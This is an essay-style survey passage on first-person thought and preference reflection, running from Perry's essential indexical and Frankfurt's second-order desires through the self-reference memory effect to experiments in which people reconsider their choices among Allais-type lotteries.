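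Perry's own, more famous example comes from *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry, 1979). He recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to warn whoever was spilling it. The trail grew thicker with each lap, but he never caught up with anyone. Finally he realised that the sugar was coming from his own cart, stopped, and fixed the torn sack. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he changed his behaviour only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

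Words like "I", "here" and "now" are *indexicals*, which refer to different things depending on who uses them, where and when. Perry called some of them essential, because an explanation of what someone did fails without them. "I came to believe that John Perry is making a mess" explains why Perry stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings the indexical back. Similarly, a professor who has known all morning that a meeting starts at noon gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts now.

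Perry argued that "I" could not be replaced by a description such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi", because he would still have needed to believe that he was that philosopher. He might also have forgotten that he had shaved, in which case the description would be wrong but his belief that he was making a mess would still be true. Nor was it enough to have a belief about the right person under some other description. If the supermarket had mirrors and Perry mistook his reflection for another shopper, he would believe that the man he saw, who is in fact John Perry, was making a mess, and he would walk faster to catch him.

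His solution was to distinguish what a person believes from the state they are in when they believe it. Shoppers who each think "I am making a mess" are in the same kind of state, and each looks in their own cart, but each believes something about a different person. Conversely, a person can believe the same thing while in different states. The professor believes before, at and after noon that the meeting starts at noon, but he first prepares, then goes, and later apologises.

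### The two gods, and thoughts that cannot mistake their subject

In the same year, the philosopher David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world that can be stated without words like "I". One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, so each still has something to learn. Lewis concluded that to believe something is to attribute a property to oneself. For example, a god who learns that he is the one on the tallest mountain attributes to himself the property of living there.

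Some philosophers doubt that the gods really know everything about their world. Robert Stalnaker thought that ignorance about who one is can always be described as ignorance about which possible world is real, even if the worlds differ only in who occupies which place. He and Lewis disagree about what beliefs are, but both accept that the god who does not know which mountain he lives on lacks something that matters for what he should do.

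Sydney Shoemaker had shown in 1968 that some thoughts about oneself can't go wrong in the way Perry's did at the mirror. Suppose someone in a tangled car accident sees a broken arm and thinks "my arm is broken". They can be right that an arm is broken but wrong about whose it is. Someone who feels pain and thinks "I am in pain" cannot make that mistake. They might confuse a pain with intense cold, but it makes no sense for them to ask "someone is in pain, but is it me?" Philosophers call this *immunity to error through misidentification*, an idea Shoemaker took from Ludwig Wittgenstein.

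Shoemaker argued that people must know some things about themselves without first identifying anyone as themselves. To identify a person in a photograph as oneself, one has to know that they share some feature with oneself, such as a scar, and so must already know "I have a scar". If that knowledge also required identifying oneself, one would have to know of another shared feature, and so on without end.

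Some philosophers think people with schizophrenia provide a counterexample, because they sometimes report thoughts in their minds that belong to someone else. Others reply that these patients know whose mind the thoughts are in, and are mistaken only about who produced them. The second reading seems more natural, though it means the immunity covers less than one might have supposed, because a person can know that a thought is in their own mind without knowing whether they produced it.

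### Does action need "I"?

Perry's cases are persuasive partly because gaining the right first-person belief visibly changes what someone does. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in their 2013 book *The Inessential Indexical* that this doesn't show action in general needs first-person beliefs. *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (Cappelen and Dever, 2017) gives the example of François, who is about to be shot. He believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that if François ducks under the table he won't be. François ducks, and Cappelen and Dever think these beliefs and this desire completely explain why.

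The obvious reply is that the explanation would fail if François didn't know that he was François. José Luis Bermúdez based his defence of Perry on this point, arguing that an explanation is incomplete if someone could have every belief and desire it mentions and still not act. But Ofra Magidor pointed out that François would also stay put if he were paralysed or weak-willed, and nobody thinks every explanation of an action has to mention that the person was not paralysed. Similarly, an explanation of why a match lit can be complete without mentioning that the match was dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* sets out Bermúdez's defence and the responses to it.

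Dilip Ninan and Stephan Torre found a better test. Suppose Anais is in the room and has the same beliefs and desires about François as he does. François ducks, and Anais runs for help. Defenders of the indexical can explain the difference by saying that François believes he himself is François and Anais doesn't believe that she is. Cappelen and Dever explain it by what each person can do. On their "action inventory" model, a person constantly compares their intentions with the actions available to them and acts when the two match, and only François can perform the action "François ducks".

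Ninan objected that both of them can duck, so the model does not explain why only François does. Torre imagined that Anais has a magical power to make François duck but doesn't know she has it. She presumably wouldn't use it, which suggests that having an action available isn't enough and that one also has to believe it is available to oneself.

Cappelen and Dever answered that they never meant the action inventory to describe how people work. They need only one possible case of action without first-person belief, and they offer several. A helpful god could put François under the table as soon as François believes that François is in danger. A distracted chief executive, Jeeve Stobs, could have assistants who monitor his brain and bring him a beer whenever he wants one, so that he never has to know where he or the beer is. Cappelen and Dever grant that a less helpful god might wait for François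 to believe "I am François", but see no reason why every god must do so.

This is a strong argument against the claim that nothing could act without thinking "I". It is much weaker as an argument about people. They have neither gods nor assistants to turn their thoughts into action, so something in a human being has to connect the thought that a certain person is in danger with that person's muscles. Ruth Millikan proposed in 1990 that an "active self-name" does this. It is a mental name for a person whose behaviour one knows how to control directly. In her view such a name isn't indexical, because its reference doesn't depend on the situation in which one uses it. If Millikan is right, Perry was wrong about indexicals, but people still need a special way of thinking about themselves in order to act, which is all that first-person thought requires as defined at the start.

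The case for "now" is stronger. Morgan, in *Temporal indexicals are essential*, considers it an open question whether action requires "I", but thinks it clearly requires "now". A plausible reason is that a fixed mental name could stay attached to a person's body, which they keep all their life, but not to the present moment. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry still argues that essential indexicals exist, at least in the sense he gave the term in 1979.

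People might need first-person thought to act but not to work things out. Perry illustrates the difference with a man who wrote a hiking guide to a wilderness and is now lost in it. He knows every trail and the best way out from each lake, but doesn't know which lake he is at. On a true-or-false exam about the area, he would give the same answers before and after finding out, unless a question contained a phrase like "that lake in front of me". He can still plan a route out from any lake, but he can't use the plan until he knows where he is. For many everyday problems, such as getting out of the wilderness, a general solution isn't enough.

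### Remembering words about oneself

Psychologists gave "self-reference" a third meaning in the 1970s. Rogers, Kuiper and Kirker (1977), in *Self-Reference and the Encoding of Personal Information*, showed 32 students 40 adjectives, such as "shy" and "outgoing", one at a time. Before each word, the students saw one of four questions: was the word in big letters, did it rhyme with another word, did it mean the same as another word, or did it describe them? Each student answered each question for ten words. The students weren't told there would be a memory test, but afterwards they had three minutes to write down all the adjectives they could remember.

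Earlier experiments had shown that people remember words better after thinking about what the words mean than after thinking about how they look or sound. Rogers and colleagues found the same, but the students remembered words best after deciding whether the words described them, especially when they had answered yes. A second experiment with a different procedure gave the same result. The researchers concluded that people have an organised body of knowledge about themselves, and that comparing a word with it leaves a richer memory.

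This body of knowledge can also cause memory errors. In a related experiment, people rated how well 84 adjectives described them. Two and a half months later, they saw half of the adjectives and then tried to pick these out from the full list. The better an adjective described them, the more likely they were to pick it by mistake.

Cynthia Symons and Blair Johnson combined the research in a 1997 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. They measured the size of the effect as

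d = (average recall after self-judgments − average recall after other judgments) / standard deviation

and found an average of about 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, someone with an average score after self-judgments would do better than about 69% of people after other judgments. The effect was larger when the comparison was with judging a word's meaning (about 0.65) than with judging whether the word described someone else (about 0.35). It was smaller still when the other person was someone close.

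These comparisons help show whether the self has some special power in memory or is just a subject that people know a lot about. Symons and Johnson favoured the second explanation. People have thought about themselves a great deal, so they can easily connect a new word with other things they know and with the other words on the list. A 1986 experiment by Stanley Klein and John Kihlstrom supports this. When they gave people an ordinary task that led them to sort words into categories, the advantage of self-judgments disappeared.

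The basic effect has replicated well. *An online paradigm for exploring the self-reference effect* (2017) reports four studies, with 658 people in total, in which participants remembered words better after judging whether the words described them than after judging the words' meaning (d = 0.63). The effect is weaker in some groups, including older people and members of non-Western cultures, according to *The self-reference effect as a behavioral indicator of identity disturbances*.

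Researchers still disagree about the explanation. He, Han and Shi (2021), in *Self-Reference Effect Induced by Self-Cues Presented During Retrieval*, had people learn abstract shapes and linked some of them to the participants only during the memory test. People still recognised those shapes better, so richer learning can't explain the whole effect. In another version of the effect, people better remember things that appear alongside something of their own, such as their name, without being asked to judge themselves. Kim and Philipps (2026), in *The self-specificity of the incidental self-reference effect*, found that this depends on relevance to oneself and not on familiarity. That is some evidence, though only for this version, that the self is more than a well-known subject. The 1997 explanation could still account for most of the classic effect.

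Judging whether "reliable" describes oneself is a first-person thought, but like knowing that one is bad at names, it is not introspection. It also doesn't require considering whether one would like to be more reliable. The experiments show that relating things to oneself helps people remember them. This could help with problems that depend on remembering the right fact, but the benefit is modest, and people can get much of it by organising what they learn in other ways.

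### Hofstadter's strange loop

Hofstadter presented his view in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and developed it in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007). A strange loop, in his sense, occurs when someone moves step by step through the levels of a system and ends up back where they started. His model is Gödel's sentence, which is about whole numbers and, because of Gödel's code, also about itself.

Hofstadter thought that something similar happens in the brain. Patterns of brain activity, which he called symbols, come to stand for things such as dogs, chairs and grandmothers. One especially complicated symbol comes to stand for the person whose brain it is. It grows out of what the person does and how others react, and it affects what the person does next, which changes it again. On this view, the "I" is that loop, and there is nothing further behind it.

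Hofstadter also drew on Gödel to explain how such a pattern could matter. Someone who checked one possible proof after another would never learn why G has no proof, but the reason is clear once they see what G means. He thought that explaining human action is similar. We would say that a person wrote an apology because they felt ashamed, rather than list which neurons fired.

The most common objection is that self-reference is too simple to explain what makes a mind. The line of Python above prints its own text without understanding anything, and Gödel's sentence is a string of signs. Hofstadter anticipated this objection and said that not every loop is enough. A television camera pointed at its own screen produces an endless corridor of images, but he said it has no self because it doesn't sort what it receives into categories. He thought a mind also needs a large stock of symbols.

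This reply works, but it gives up much of the original claim. If the camera lacks a mind because it lacks concepts, then concepts may be what matters, and a loop may simply be the result of something with enough concepts applying them to itself. Testing whether the loop makes a difference of its own would require studying a creature with the full range of human concepts except a concept of itself, and no such creature is available.

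Gödel's kind of self-reference also differs from a person's, because G is about itself only under a code that Gödel chose. If the formulas were numbered differently, G would still be a truth about numbers, but it would generally no longer be about G. Von Neumann's machine does not depend on an outside reader, because its builder follows the blueprint. But the builder would follow a blueprint of another machine in the same way, and nothing in the machine identifies its own blueprint as its own. In this it resembles Castañeda's soldier reading about the hero, although the soldier could find out that he is the hero.

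The loop that Hofstadter described in the brain is closer to what Perry had in mind than to Gödel's construction, because the way a person represents themselves changes what they do. The main difference from Gödel is that G depends on an exact description of itself, as von Neumann's machine depends on a complete blueprint of its parts, and people have no such description of themselves. Perry could stop making a mess without knowing how his mind worked, and Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could act on their choices while being wrong about what caused them. Hofstadter may be right that a self is a representation that feeds back into the behaviour it represents, but that idea has little to do with Gödel's construction and would need support from evidence about brains and behaviour.

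## Preferences about one's own preferences, from 1971

Preference reflection means asking whether one wants to have the preferences one has. John Perry didn't need it to stop his cart when he realised that he was the one spilling sugar, but he would have been doing it if he had asked whether he wanted to be someone who cares about spilled sugar. Most later work on the subject starts from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person".

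### Frankfurt's persons and wantons

Frankfurt wanted to know what makes something a person. The philosopher P. F. Strawson had defined a person as anything with both a body and states of consciousness, but that definition also fits a dog. Frankfurt looked for a trait that people commonly suppose only humans have, while allowing that some animals might have it and some humans might not. He thought the trait was wanting one's own desires to be a certain way.

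Frankfurt used the word "will" for a desire that moves someone to act, or would do so if they acted. A student at midnight may want both to finish a proof and to sleep. If they go to bed, the desire to sleep was their will. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt pointed out that someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. He imagined a physician who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them better. The physician does not want to take the drug, and might sensibly lock it away before the craving begins.

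The student also wants the desire to finish to be the one they act on. Frankfurt called such a wish a *second-order volition*, and thought that having second-order volitions is essential to being a person. He called a being without them a *wanton*. In his view, all non-human animals with desires are wantons, and so are very young children. Adults can be wanton at times, when they act on a desire without caring whether it is the one that moves them.

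Frankfurt compared three drug addicts who all have the same irresistible craving:

- The unwilling addict hates the addiction and struggles against it, always without success. This addict wants the desire to refrain to win, but the craving wins.
- The wanton addict may also feel pulled both ways, but does not care which desire wins.
- The willing addict is delighted with the addiction, and would try to bring the craving back if it faded.

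According to Frankfurt, someone has freedom of the will if they are free to have the will they want. The unwilling addict does not have the will they want, and can truthfully say that they take the drug against their will. The wanton addict lacks freedom of the will too, because they do not want any particular will. The willing addict has the will they want but would have it even if they did not want it, so their will is not free either. Frankfurt nevertheless thought that the willing addict takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for doing so.

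Second-order volitions do not have to be moral or carefully considered. Frankfurt said that people can form them on a whim, and that some people who want to be kind simply are kind, without forethought or struggle. Someone can therefore be a person in his sense without reflecting much on their preferences.

### A wanton who reasons well

Frankfurt wrote that a wanton may "possess and employ rational faculties of a high order". The wanton addict might think of an ingenious way to get the drug, compare it with other plans and pick the safest, without ever asking whether the desire for the drug is worth having. Frankfurt also thought that only a being that can reason can become critical of its own will. If he was right, reflecting on one's preferences requires intelligence, but solving problems one already wants to solve does not require such reflection. The psychologist Keith Stanovich later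 used the rational wanton in his theory of how reflection differs from measured intelligence.

Frankfurt was making a point about concepts, and gave no evidence that any real adult reasons well while being wholly wanton. Some problems are also hard to solve without treating one's own desires as part of the problem. Suppose the wanton addict wants a holiday next month, but foresees spending the money on drugs first. A good planner would give the money to a friend to look after. The addict could do this by predicting their own desires, without judging which is better, even though it looks very much like wanting one desire to win over another.

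### Jeffrey's smoker

Economists commonly treat preferences as comparisons between bundles of goods. This leaves no place for preferences about preferences, because a preference is not a good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, most philosophers think that people compare propositions. "I prefer abstaining to smoking" is a proposition, so a person can prefer that it be true. Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theory already used propositions, applied this idea in 1974 to describe a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would rather have the opposite preference.

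In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a proposition X is the average value of the ways in which X could be true, weighted by how likely each of them is if X is true:

des(X) = Σ P(w | X) × des(w)

Here w stands for one of those ways. A person prefers X to Y when X has the higher desirability. Suppose a smoker gives these values to the four possible combinations of preference and action:

| | Smokes | Abstains |
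|---|---|---|
| Prefers smoking | 4 | 1 |
| Prefers abstaining | 2 | 10 |

The smoker knows they prefer smoking, so tonight they would get 4 from smoking and 1 from abstaining, and they smoke. But if they always act on their preference, preferring to abstain would get them 10 instead of 4, so they would rather have that preference. These conclusions don't contradict each other, because the first comes from comparing actions and the second from comparing preferences.

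The smoker does not even have to be sure of acting on their preference. If they do so with probability p, the desirabilities are

prefer smoking: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

prefer abstaining: 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

Preferring abstaining is better whatever p is.

As long as the smoker prefers smoking, abstaining gives them the worst of the four outcomes, so their second-order preference does not imply that they should put out the cigarette. It matters when they can do something to change what they prefer. Suppose a treatment is certain to work, but its expense and discomfort reduce the value by 3. It is then worth 10 − 3 = 7, which is better than the 4 they get now. If the treatment works only half the time, it is worth (10 + 4)/2 − 3 = 4, the same as continuing to smoke.

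Now suppose the smoker is unsure what they prefer. They assign probability q to really preferring abstaining, and neither smoking nor abstaining would change that estimate. Smoking is then worth 4 − 2q and abstaining 1 + 9q, so abstaining is better whenever q is above 3/11, or about 27%. Someone who is 70% sure that they prefer smoking is therefore mistaken. Abstaining has the higher desirability for them, which in Jeffrey's theory means that they prefer it.

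### Sen's rankings of rankings

The economist Amartya Sen applied a similar idea to whole rankings. Economists often use a single ranking of the options to describe what a person chooses, what is good for them and what they think they ought to do. In "Rational Fools" (1977), Sen argued that someone with only one such ranking would be rather foolish, because they could not tell these things apart. He proposed that people can also rank the rankings. A meat-eater who wishes they liked vegetarian food more prefers a ranking they do not have to the one they have. Ten options can be ranked in more than three million ways, but a person can compare a few of them without considering the rest.

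Sen had used the idea in 1974 to discuss the *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which two people who each pursue their own interest both end up worse off. Suppose two housemates share a dirty kitchen. Each would most like the other to clean it alone, would rather both clean it than neither, and would least like to clean it alone. Whatever one does, the other is better off not cleaning, so the kitchen stays dirty.

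Now suppose that both housemates act as if they most preferred cleaning together. If they trust each other, they clean the kitchen, and both are better off even by their original rankings. People with a third set of preferences might clean whatever their housemate does. Sen suggested that a moral ranking could put this third set at the top, the preference for cleaning together next and the self-interested one at the bottom.

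This gives each housemate a reason to want the other to have better preferences, but a weaker reason to want better preferences of their own. A housemate who comes to always prefer cleaning, while the other stays selfish, ends up cleaning alone, which they originally liked least. A housemate who wants to cooperate only when the other does is safer, as long as they can tell what the other will do.

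### Is a higher-order desire only another desire?

The philosopher Gary Watson (not the behaviourist who attacked introspection) criticised Frankfurt's account in 1975. The unwilling addict craves the drug, wants to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to win. Watson thought that adding higher-order desires to the conflict was "just to increase the number of contenders". It is not clear why the addict's wish about their desires should count as what they themselves want if the craving does not. A person might even be wanton about their second-order desires, and not care which of them wins.

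One could reply that a second-order desire has authority if the person wants to have it, but that third-order desire would then need the same support, and so on without end. The student who wishes they did not want to quit may suspect that the wish is only pride, and wish to be rid of it. If the series stops at a desire that needs no support, it is hard to see why the first desire needed any.

Watson's solution was to distinguish desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash their opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing any value in it. For Watson, people act freely when they do what they most value. He also observed that people deciding what to do usually ask which action is most worth doing, not which of their desires should win. On this account, people can evaluate their options without thinking about their preferences. Watson later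 conceded that people sometimes wholeheartedly do things they do not think best, such as spending an evening on harmless fun, without feeling taken over by an alien desire.

Frankfurt anticipated this regress of higher-order desires in 1971. He said that when a person commits themselves decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no further question arises. In *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, Norris (2010) finds this answer makeshift and compares it to Bertrand Russell's rule, which kept paradoxes out of logic by forbidding expressions that apply to themselves. Norris thinks Frankfurt has to accept either an endless series of desires or a commitment that the person can no longer question, and that such a commitment leaves little room for the freedom Frankfurt was trying to explain.

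Frankfurt gave a better answer in a 1987 essay, "Identification and Wholeheartedness". Someone who adds up a column of figures could keep checking the result forever, but it is not arbitrary to stop once they are confident that more checking would give the same answer. In the same way, a person can stop reflecting on a desire once they have no doubts left about it. In 1992 Frankfurt added that the person only has to be satisfied with the desire, which means having no interest in changing it. Satisfaction is not another desire, so it does not need a higher one to support it.

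The comparison with arithmetic is helpful, but a sum has a right answer however confident the person adding it up is, and it is unclear what the right answer would be for a desire. The philosopher Michael Bratman also pointed out that people may have no interest in changing because they are exhausted or depressed.

Someone else might even have produced the satisfaction. In *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will* (1988), Eleonore Stump discusses a man who stays in a room because scientists control his will through a device in his brain. If the device also made him want to have that will, Frankfurt's theory would seem to count him as free, although the scientists would still be controlling him. Stump proposes counting a second-order volition only if it comes from the person's own reasoning, conscious or not, about which desire it would be good to act on.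 This helps if the scientists implant only a wish, but the problem would remain if they could implant the reasoning too.

David Velleman also gave reasons a central place in his 1992 paper "What Happens When Someone Acts?". He imagined meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's remarks provoke him, his replies get sharper and they part in anger. Later he realises that a resolve to end the friendship had built up in him and sharpened his replies. His motives explain everything he did, yet he doesn't seem to have ended the friendship on purpose, because he took no part in deciding to. Velleman argued that taking part requires a desire to act for reasons. This desire adds its strength to whichever motive seems to offer the best reasons, so a weak motive can outweigh a strong craving.

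A person cannot stand back and judge the desire to act for reasons as they might judge a craving, because judging a desire means looking for reasons for and against it. If someone decides to be more spontaneous because always weighing things up makes them miserable, they are still acting for a reason.

Velleman's answer to the regress seems better than Frankfurt's because it explains why the questions end, while Frankfurt's only allows people to stop asking them. But it makes preferences about preferences less important. People can act for reasons when they choose a train as well as when they struggle with an addiction, and choosing a train rarely involves asking which desires one would like to have.

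### What people count as someone's true self

Frankfurt's example is persuasive partly because the unwilling addict's craving does not seem to be part of who the addict really is. Experimental philosophers, who survey people about such cases, have found that this impression may have little to do with second-order desires. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, begins with Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she did not. In a reversed version, Sandra feels a strong aversion to heroin but wishes she could get over it and join her friends, who all use the drug. According to Knobe, people tend to think the aversion is part of her true self, whereas they would think it foreign to her if they judged by which feeling she rejects.

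He explains this by saying that people assume a person's true self draws them towards what is good, and judge what is good by their own standards. In a 2014 study he ran with George Newman and Paul Bloom, participants read about a man who was attracted to other men but believed that acting on the attraction was wrong. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to say that the attraction came from his true self.

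To remove this influence, Knobe suggests a case in which neither desire seems better than the other. Sandra, a student, stays up at night reading about one subject but always concludes on reflection that she should study a different one. He reports that most people think her true self is in the urge to read about the first subject, even though she rejects that urge.

These results are a good reason not to rely on the unwilling addict as evidence for Frankfurt's theory, since most readers disapprove of heroin. The theory treats the Sandra who cannot overcome her aversion in the same way as the addict, but many people would probably hesitate to say that her will is not free. The results do not refute Frankfurt, who was not trying to describe what people ordinarily mean by a true self and who said that second-order volitions can be capricious.

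### Ji's model of second-order preference

Economists usually infer people's preferences from their choices. This makes second-order preferences hard to detect, because a smoker who wishes they preferred to abstain may buy the same cigarettes as one who is happy to smoke. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (Ji, 2026) starts from an argument about dirty dishes. A husband asks his wife why she didn't just tell him to wash them, and she answers that he should want to. She cares about the dishes and also about what his choice reveals about him.

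Ji therefore studies how an evaluator, who may be the chooser or someone else, ranks choices given what else the chooser could have had. Ji assumes that the evaluator values a choice both for its outcome and for showing that the chooser preferred that outcome to everything else available. The rankings must also obey expected utility theory, which values a gamble by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Ji proves that, given these and some further axioms, there is only one way to divide the evaluator's ranking into a preference about outcomes and a second-order preference.

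Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, an earlier draft, first considers an evaluator who does not care about outcomes. The value of choosing x from a menu A is then

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

The function v gives the value of each option according to the preferences that the evaluator thinks the chooser should ideally have. The reference option r(A) is a choice from the menu that earns neither credit nor blame. (It can be a gamble between the options.)

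The most important axiom, Relativity, requires that for any two menus, some choice from one is exactly as good as some choice from the other. Otherwise every choice from one menu would be better than every choice from the other, and the evaluator would just be ranking menus. For example, an investor who wants a partner who cares about money should prefer someone who took $10 over nothing to someone who took $20 when they could have had $30. The axiom also implies that choosing from a menu with only one option is always worth zero, since it reveals nothing about the chooser.

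Evaluators with the same ideals can judge choices differently if they use different reference options. In Ji's example, a parent assigns a value of 10 to homework, 2 to playing outside and 0 to television. Bob can choose between homework and television, and does his homework 55% of the time. Cindy can choose between playing outside and television, and always plays outside.

| The parent compares each choice with | Bob | Cindy |
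|---|---|---|
| The best option available | 5.5 − 10 = −4.5 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| The worst option available | 5.5 − 0 = 5.5 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

A parent who compares choices with the best available option would reward Cindy, and one who compares them with the worst would reward Bob.

If the evaluator also cares about outcomes, the value of the outcome u(x) is added:

U(x, A) = u(x) + v(x) − v(r(A))

This formula explains why a second-order preference is hard to see. If the menu never changes, the last term is constant, and u + v is just an ordinary ranking of the options. A smoker who only ever chooses between smoking and abstaining therefore cannot reveal a second-order preference, because it can show up only when the options change.

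Ji's example of this is someone dividing money between themselves and a stranger. They can split it fairly, with 5 each, or keep 6 and give the stranger 4. They think they ought to care about the stranger's share but expect to care about their own. In one version of Ji's model, the value of the reference option is the largest total the two people could receive minus the largest amount the chooser could keep, which here is 10 − 6 = 4. The fair split gives the stranger 5, so choosing it has a value of 5 − 4 = 1, which Ji interprets as pride.

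If they can also choose to give 7 to each person, the value of the reference option rises to 14 − 7 = 7, and choosing the new division is worth 7 − 7 = 0. They feel no pride, because they have given nothing up. If each unit of their own money is worth k to them as an outcome, they get 7k with the new option and 5k + 1 without it. When k is less than 0.5, they would rather not have the new option, even though it gives both people more money. Ji points out that earlier models, in which people avoid options to escape temptation or guilt, do not predict this.

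Removing the option would be good evidence that someone cares about what their choices reveal. But someone who cares might still leave it on the menu. Removing it is also a choice, and it costs the stranger money, so they might feel guilty rather than proud. Ji therefore proposes another test, in which the recipient sees how several people have divided money in the past and picks one of them to make the division. Even a recipient who cares only about money has to consider the preferences of the person they pick. They should rank someone who chose the fair division over the selfish one first, someone who had no choice next, and someone who chose the selfish division over the fair one last. This test avoids the problem of guilt, but it concerns other people's preferences and does not show that anyone reflects on their own.

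Ji also defines preferring a preference as preferring to behave as if one had it. Under this definition, a former smoker who never smokes but hates still craving cigarettes is no different from one who has lost the craving. Frankfurt's question about which desires people want to have, however, applies to both. Researchers can also learn whether people evaluate their own preferences by showing them their choices and asking whether they stand by them, as experimenters have done since 1974.

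## Experiments in which people reconsider their choices, 1974 to 2026

At a conference in Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais asked the American statistician Leonard Savage to choose between lotteries. Savage's choices broke a rule of the theory of rational choice he was developing. After thinking it over, Savage decided that the rule was right, and wrote two years later that in changing his choices he had "corrected an error". Allais disagreed, and thought a reasonable person could make Savage's original choices and stand by them.

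Savage's theory became the standard account of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* describes experiments since the mid-1960s that have cast doubt on whether people actually choose this way. Those experiments can't settle the disagreement with Allais, since people may break a rule because they reject it or because they haven't noticed they are breaking it. To find out which, researchers have had people reflect on their preferences by showing them their own choices next to the rule and asking what they want to change.

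### Three rules and a pair of lotteries

A *choice axiom* is a consistency rule for choices. Most of the argument has been about these:

- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers coffee to tea and tea to juice should prefer coffee to juice.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: someone who picks soup from a menu of soup, salad and pie should still pick soup over salad when the pie has run out.
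- *Independence*: someone who prefers a bicycle to a radio should prefer a 10% chance of the bicycle to a 10% chance of the radio, as long as the other 90% is the same in both cases. The same should hold if the prizes are themselves lotteries.

Transitivity is easy to defend. Someone who prefers coffee to tea, tea to juice and juice to coffee might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink they started with, three pennies poorer. Independence sounds just as harmless, but Allais found choices in which many people break it. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets, and the prizes are in millions of francs:

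| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B, because A makes them rich for certain, and D over C, because the chances of winning are nearly the same and D's prize is much bigger. No one who follows expected utility theory can choose both. Let u(x) be the value a person puts on winning x million, with u(0) = 0. Choosing A over B means that

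u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.89 × u(100), and so 0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500)

Choosing D over C means that 0.10 × u(500) > 0.11 × u(100), which is the opposite.

The table also shows why Savage changed his mind. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whether one chooses A or B, and the same whether one chooses C or D, so they seem irrelevant to either choice. Without the column for those tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Allais replied that the column matters, because someone who takes B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain fortune, whereas someone who takes D will probably win nothing anyway.

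### Reading the arguments

In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business people written defences of both positions and then interviewed them about their choices. Many moved towards Savage's rules, but they may have taken the interviewer's explanations as advice. So in 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky left out the interview. They had 29 people make a pair of choices like the one above. Those who had followed independence then read an argument for Allais's position, and those who had broken it read one for Savage's. Everyone then chose again, and 17 of the 29 chose as Allais would have.

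In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky had other people rate the arguments before choosing. These people tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but their choices mostly agreed with Savage. Slovic and Tversky couldn't explain the difference, which is a reason not to rely on either result alone. The money was also imaginary, and 29 people are too few to show how common either position is.

Humphrey and Kruse repeated the first experiment in 2024 with 147 people, who could win real money. Before reading anything, 60 of them broke the independence rule and 87 followed it. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 changed their choices to follow the rule. After reading Allais's argument, 33 of the 87 changed their choices to break it. The share of people who broke the rule stayed at about 41%, though nearly half of all participants had switched.

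The violations became much more one-sided. At first, about as many people chose B and C as chose A and D. Afterwards, 50 people chose A and D and only 11 chose B and C. This suggests that people weren't just obeying whatever they read, because the pattern Allais had given a reason for became more common while the other became rarer. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody gave them an argument for choosing B and C.

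The results are hard to reconcile with Savage's view that people who break independence would want to correct themselves once they understood it. About half of them did correct themselves, but more than a few of the people who already followed the rule abandoned it after reading one short argument. That would be unlikely if understanding the rule were enough to make people follow it. Some of those who abandoned it had probably followed it by accident.

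### Choosing the rules before the lotteries

An argument from an experimenter can feel like pressure. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, had people choose their own rules instead, and then confronted them with their own decisions. The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, went through three stages:

1. They looked at rules drawn with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to have the experimenters apply it for them or to make the choice themselves later.
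2. They made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which the researchers had picked because people tend to break a rule when they make them.
3. They saw each clash between a rule they had accepted and their choices. They could change the lotteries, give up the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

The experimenters paid each person for one decision drawn at random from any of the stages, so accepting a bad rule could cost money.

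People might accept an axiom just because an experimenter offers it, or to avoid the effort of choosing, so Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of transitivity, for example, says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. Participants accepted the six standard axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time.

But accepting a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, and those who had not broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. People seem to have wanted their choices to be consistent without being able to tell, while choosing, whether they were. In the third stage, they responded to the clashes like this:

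| Rule accepted and then broken | Clashes | Changed lotteries to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(In the remaining cases, people changed something else, for example by switching to another pair of choices that still broke the rule.)

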